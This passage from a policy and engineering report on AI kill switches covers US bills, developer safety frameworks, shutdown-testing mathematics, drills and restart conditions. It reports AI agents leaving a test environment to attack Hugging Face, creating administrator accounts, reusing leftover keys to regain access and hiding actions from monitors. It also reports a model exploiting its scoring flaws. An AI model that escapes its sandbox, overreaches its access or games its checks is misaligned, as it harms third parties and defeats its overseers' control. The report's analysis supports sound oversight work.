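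Neither bill would clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. OpenAI could claim the exclusion, but the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. Congress could settle this by ending the exclusion once a system reaches an outside network. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but the Secretary would have had to foresee harm on the scale of 50 casualties or a billion dollars.

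The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the Under Secretary could raise this threshold by regulation, but mentions no power to lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the law would gradually cover fewer of those models. The Kill Switch Act instead covers systems that would cost over $100 million to train at current cloud prices and that earn their operator at least $500 million a year. The department would update these definitions annually.

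Both bills were still in committee in late November. The Kill Switch Act is with the House Homeland Security Committee, and its main sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, after which it would have to be reintroduced. The FRONTIER Act went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Crowell & Moring article also describes a September bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to guard against the risks.

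The FRONTIER Act may change considerably. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but the Associated Press expects any AI law to be hard to pass, partly because Trump opposes measures that could hold the industry back.

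### What the developers have promised

Company policies could fill some of these gaps, but Perez found that the main developers' safety frameworks don't commit them to being able to halt a running model. He examined Anthropic's version 3.4 (July 2026), Google DeepMind's version 3.1 (April 2026) and OpenAI's version 2 (April 2025). Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in some circumstances, depending on what its competitors are doing. Google DeepMind would withhold a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. If a model reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, the company would halt further development of it until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

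OpenAI had to consider that last promise in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued. Perez presents this as an example of what halting development means in practice. OpenAI did not plainly break its promise, because it had not established that Astra was over the threshold. Whether it broke the promise depends on whether being unable to rule out a crossing counts as one.

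Microsoft's older *Responsible AI Standard*, from 2022, is more specific about systems already in use. It requires developers to describe how they would roll back a system or turn off a feature, and how long either change would take to reach every user. But even this standard doesn't require anyone to build the mechanisms for doing so if they don't already exist.

The frameworks don't include everything the companies do. OpenAI's 30-minute rule commits it to pause certain tests and training runs, and Anthropic withdrew two models within hours in June. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had rolled back some of a model's training in February after finding that the model exploited flaws in its scoring. The companies can clearly stop their own models, but customers and regulators have no promise about how fast they would do so, under what conditions and with what proof. California's SB 53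 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a halting time written into a framework would carry legal weight in the state.

### Should a government be able to order a stop?

A company loses money when it stops its own model, and it may not know that the model is attacking somebody else. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that a developer who notices a fault in another company's system could need days to reach the right people, and that a government may have to stop several companies' systems at once. OpenAI's slow discovery that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face supports the first point. Rep. Lieu argues in his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) that the need for a kill switch is growing as AI moves from answering questions to taking actions.

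The United States also has a power of this kind already. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the June order showed that the government has enormous power over AI but no coherent rules for using it. A statute that set such rules could therefore protect developers as well as the public. Anthropic disputed the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

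Critics object that the triggers are vague. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that it is dangerously unclear who would order a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act is open to this criticism because it counts any concealment of an action from a monitor as an incident, however harmless. If a service handled ten million requests a day and an agent hid something in one of every million, the developer would have to report ten incidents a day. The bill requires orders to be proportionate to the incident but doesn't limit reports in this way. It should set a minimum level of harm or risk for both.

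A government might also misuse the power, for instance to punish a company it dislikes. This fear has some basis, because the government never published technical findings to support its June order. To limit misuse, the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to give written reasons for a final order, send every order to Congress within three days and justify the order at a hearing if the developer requests one. The Act would also be the only legal way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to the Act. But officials could avoid these limits by giving a different reason for restricting a model, and the Secretary may choose who conducts the hearing. Letting a judge review the first order within days would be a stronger protection.

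The US Constitution may limit laws that restrict the release of AI models or require shutting them down. *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI*, published by the think tank AEI, cites a ruling that protects computer code as speech because it is a way of exchanging ideas about programming. It also finds that the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry, does not clearly give the government power to stop an AI system. The speech argument is probably strongest against a ban on publishing weights or code, and seems weaker against an order to halt an agent that is breaking into other companies' servers.

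A shutdown could also hurt people who depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses it by requiring officials who write the rules to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving work to an earlier version. The bill doesn't repeat the infrastructure requirement for emergency orders, but it should, because officials acting in a hurry are more likely to overlook users such as hospitals.

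Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and argues that a mandatory kill switch would itself cause a disaster. For example, an attacker could take over the switch and halt systems that are working properly. The danger would be serious if the government held a button connected to every developer's servers, but neither bill would create one. Officials would send an order to the company, whose staff would carry it out with controls that a hosted service largely has already. An attacker could still forge an order, so the developer should confirm any order by calling a government number it obtained beforehand. Staff could pause the riskiest activity during the call, which would take a few minutes.

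## Testing the shutdown and deciding when to restart

A developer that decides or is ordered to stop a model may be using its shutdown controls for the first time in months. In that time, a certificate may have expired, a keyholder may have left the company, or an update may have moved the agent to servers that the shutdown program doesn't cover. These faults don't interrupt the agent's work, so they have no visible effect until somebody needs to shut it down.

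### How often to test

Engineers who build emergency shutdowns for oil platforms and chemical plants have a formula for this problem. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive it for systems that have to act less than once a year. Let λ be the rate at which hidden faults arise and τ the time between tests. If λ × τ is small, it is roughly the chance that a fault arises between one test and the next. The fault could arise at any point in that interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it:

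Average chance of failure when needed ≈ λ × τ / 2

Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years:

Tested yearly: 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 1%

Tested monthly: 0.02 × (1/12) / 2 = 0.08%

At this rate, a company that tests 25 such systems every year should expect to find a fault about every second year. Managers may still be tempted to drop the tests, because about 49 in 50 find nothing.

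The formula assumes that faults arise at a steady rate, which is reasonable for a corroding valve, but software mostly fails when somebody changes it. If a company that updates its agents every week introduces one hidden fault a year, monthly tests would leave a 4% chance that the shutdown fails when needed, and weekly tests would leave a 1% chance. The company should also test after every change to an agent's servers, permissions or credentials.

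A test may also miss part of the system. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) calls a test partial if it detects some faults and leaves others hidden. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from a maker of industrial controls, gives the formula for this case. If c is the share of faults that the test can find and T is the system's lifetime, the average chance of failure is:

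c × λ × τ / 2 + (1 − c) × λ × T / 2

Suppose staff check every month that the renewal service refuses a lease, but never check that the proxy then locks the payment credential. If that leaves a fifth of the possible faults untested for five years, the average chance that the shutdown fails when needed is about 1.07%, with 0.07% from the tested faults and 1% from the untested ones. This is slightly worse than running one full test a year. Adding a full yearly test to the monthly checks lowers the total to about 0.27%.

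### Why a second channel helps less than expected

The company can also add a second way to stop the agent, such as shutting down its copies through the cloud platform. If either channel is enough and their faults are independent, the chance that both fail is (λ × τ)² / 3, or 0.013% with yearly tests. (Multiplying 1% by 1% gives slightly less, because it ignores the fact that both channels are most likely to be broken late in the interval.)

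But staff may sign in to both channels through the same login page, and if that page fails they lose both. Let β be the share of faults that affect both channels at once. The chance of failure becomes:

((1 − β) × λ × τ)² / 3 + β × λ × τ / 2

*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviews about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations to estimate β. It recommends values from 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, with 12% for shutdown valves. An industry handbook had used 5% to 7%.

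| | Tested yearly | Tested monthly |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 0.08% |
| Two channels, no shared faults | 0.013% | 0.0001% |
| Two channels, 12% of faults shared | 0.13% | 0.01% |

With two channels tested yearly, shared faults make up more than 90% of the 0.13% total, and adding a third channel would only reduce that total to 0.12%. One channel tested monthly is safer than two tested yearly, because frequent testing also finds the faults that would disable both channels.

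Valves are only a rough guide to software, and even the six installations differed widely. Some had no shared faults in certain types of equipment, while others had far more than expected. A company should therefore list everything each channel needs, including logins, network links, power and particular staff. If something on both lists fails, it can disable both channels. During an outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud, the administrators' portal depended on the failing service, according to the software vendor TierZero (2025). Microsoft had to reroute the portal before it could start the rollback.

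### A drill from start to finish

Automatic checks can test single components, but only a drill tests the staff and the equipment together. TechTarget recommends controlled drills that measure response time, verify that credentials no longer work and confirm that the agent can't ignore the stop. The company with the invoice agent could run one like this:

1. **Choose a scenario.** Forged emails have again changed suppliers' bank details. The drill leader uses test invoices that pay into the company's own account, so a failed stop costs nothing. The leader also writes down the expected result, which is that every copy halts within 333 seconds of the order.
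2. **Remove a resource.** The leader disables the company's login page and tells the on-call engineer not to answer the phone. A later drill could cut the office's internet link, which should halt the agents without any order.
3. **Trigger the stop.** At 10:00 the leader shows a clerk a suspicious payment. The clerk waits for the engineer, then reaches a second keyholder at 10:06. The keyholder can't sign in, fetches an emergency key from the safe and orders the stop at 10:14.
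4. **Measure the time to the last halted copy.** The three known copies halt by 10:19. The payment service's records show a fourth, on an engineer's laptop, which has no lease and keeps ordering payments until its credential expires at 10:52. The result is therefore 52 minutes, although most copies halted in 19.
5. **Look for leftovers.** Staff search for queued payments, scheduled tasks and helper agents. They also try every old credential to make sure that the payment service refuses it.
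6. **Repair and repeat.** They remove the copy on the laptop, give the second keyholder an emergency key and run the same drill again.

Finding everything that agents left behind can take longer than shutting them down. On 20 July, while responding to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The day before, agents in a separate test had found signing keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. If an attacker has the key that issues credentials, staff have to replace that key as well as revoke the stolen credentials, because the attacker could otherwise issue new ones.

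Repairing a shutdown system can reduce protection while the work is under way. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a two-channel system that takes a month to repair. If both channels are out of service for that month while the plant keeps running, the repair adds 57 times as much risk as hidden faults do. If the working channel stays on, the repair adds 1.4 times as much, and if the plant is shut down, the repair adds none. The company should therefore repair one channel at a time or keep the agent off until the work is finished.

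Even if all 12 monthly drills in a year succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, by the same 95% bound that applies to clean model tests. The company could automatically halt one copy every hour, which would give 8,760 tests a year and, if all of them succeeded, lower the bound to 0.03%. But those tests would cover only the machinery, not the people, who accounted for the first 14 minutes in the example.

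### What developers publish and what an outsider should see

Developers have published very little about shutdown drills. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes to check its security controls and building tools to halt tests across the company. However, its account of the attack includes no figures from drills on how long a halt takes.

Microsoft (2022) comes closest to a useful rule. Its teams must document how long it would take to roll back the entire system "across all endpoints", meaning everywhere the system runs or customers connect to it. Covering every endpoint matters because Anthropic's correction of September 2025 took two weeks to reach Amazon's platform. But the standard doesn't require teams to measure the rollback time in a drill, so an optimistic estimate could satisfy it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a redesigned standard and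 response plans for 13 kinds of incident.

Companies that use agents appear no better prepared. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks. In it, 79% reported having no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast.

A company that publishes drill results could report only the best ones, so an outside verifier should choose the date, the scenario and which resource will be unavailable, without warning the responders. The verifier should see a full list of the model's running copies, checked against the cloud provider's records, and the exact times of the shutdown order and each copy's last action. These records should come from systems that the staff being tested can't edit. The verifier also needs the results of earlier failed drills and proof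 that the company fixed the problems those drills revealed.

This kind of access has a precedent. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, with substantial access to the company's systems and staff (METR, 2026). The researcher found several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. A similar exercise could include a shutdown drill.

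### Conditions for a restart

After a real stop, staff will be under pressure to restart quickly. The law gives them little guidance. Perez found that none of the forty instruments he surveyed fully explains what a company must preserve or when it may resume operation. A company can set five conditions of its own:

- Staff have copied the logs, settings and model version to protected storage, because a restart may overwrite them.
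- They can explain what caused the incident and why earlier checks missed it.
- They have replayed the incident with the fix in place, and tried variations that the fix was not designed for.
- Somebody who doesn't depend on the system's output or revenue has approved the restart.
- The system returns with fewer users or permissions at first, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did.

OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows why the second condition matters. OpenAI had blocked the flaw its agents had used, but had not addressed their habit of looking for other routes. The agents soon found a different flaw that nobody had known about.

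It can be reasonable to restart a system with limits before staff are certain that the fix worked. Suppose keeping the invoice agent off costs £2,000 a day, and the fault has a 5% chance of remaining. A full restart could again send £240,000 to a thief in four hours, so the expected loss is £12,000, the same as the cost of keeping the agent off for six more days. If a person checks every queue of payments before it is sent, a remaining fault would cost almost nothing, and staff can restart the agent that day.

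### OpenAI's pause and the restrictions on Astra

OpenAI reported on 18 August that, after discovering the Hugging Face attack, it paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of any models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept the largest planned run on hold for longer. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

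Astra had no part in the attack, but its skill at cyberattacks led to separate restrictions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, lists the controls required before internal work with Astra could continue. They included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of the weights, and monitoring whenever Astra worked as an agent. Eleven days later, much of that work was still paused. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first, which makes sense because the results could help it decide what else to resume.

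The large training run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). By then OpenAI had preserved the evidence and, on 26 August, published its technical explanation of the attack. It had also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, adding bait to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI didn't give the number of tests, and a test based on one incident may not reveal how a model would behave in a different one.

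The approval was the weakest part, because OpenAI was still writing its rules on who may approve a restart. Its internal safety group and a board committee oversaw the repairs, but OpenAI didn't name anyone outside the company who had approved the restart. It had also described the conditions for resuming the large run only in general terms, such as more evidence of alignment, and gave no score that the models had to reach. A published threshold would have made it easier for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI was sincere about the pause. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, said this is always hard to judge from outside a lab, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

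Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause but argued that a lab should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard rather than wait for a fixed period, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI roughly did this with the large run, which it tied to new requirements rather than a date. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The two positions are compatible, because OpenAI paused when it judged that its own safeguards were not yet good enough.

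### Customers who depend on the model

Customers also need to prepare for short stops. OpenAI released Astra with a monitor that can halt an agent's task, sometimes by mistake. People using ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but OpenAI warns that the task stops for customers who connect their own software. Their software should record each completed step so that the agent can resume without repeating a payment.

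The effects of a long stop can continue after the agent restarts. Suppose the invoice agent normally handles 960 invoices a day, and staff can process half of them by hand. After 12 working days without the agent, 5,760 invoices are waiting. If the agent can work 25% faster than usual when it returns, it needs another 24 working days to clear them, and some suppliers may run out of cash before then.

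A fallback plan reduces this harm. ITPro quotes security executives who advise companies to list the processes that depend on each model, prepare fallbacks for the most important ones and avoid relying on a single provider. Smaller companies are more exposed because they have less money to spread across several models. Microsoft requires its teams to build a fallback for foreseeable failures that they can't prevent through design, and to document how long the fallback takes to start. Companies should test the fallback during the shutdown drill by having staff work with it for a few hours.

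A fallback can fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. The same government order may shut down a second model from the same developer, and a model from another developer may run on the same cloud platform. For work that can't wait, such as monitoring hospital patients, the last fallback should be trained staff with equipment that doesn't need an AI model.

Some people depend on a model emotionally. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, users organised petitions with thousands of signatures. *The Cost of Reversal* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, argues that such reactions can make a working kill switch politically unusable, and recommends planning a feature's withdrawal before its launch. For a routine retirement, the plan can include months of notice and time to try the replacement. In an emergency, the developer should stop the model first, then tell users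 why, what they can use instead and when to expect more news.
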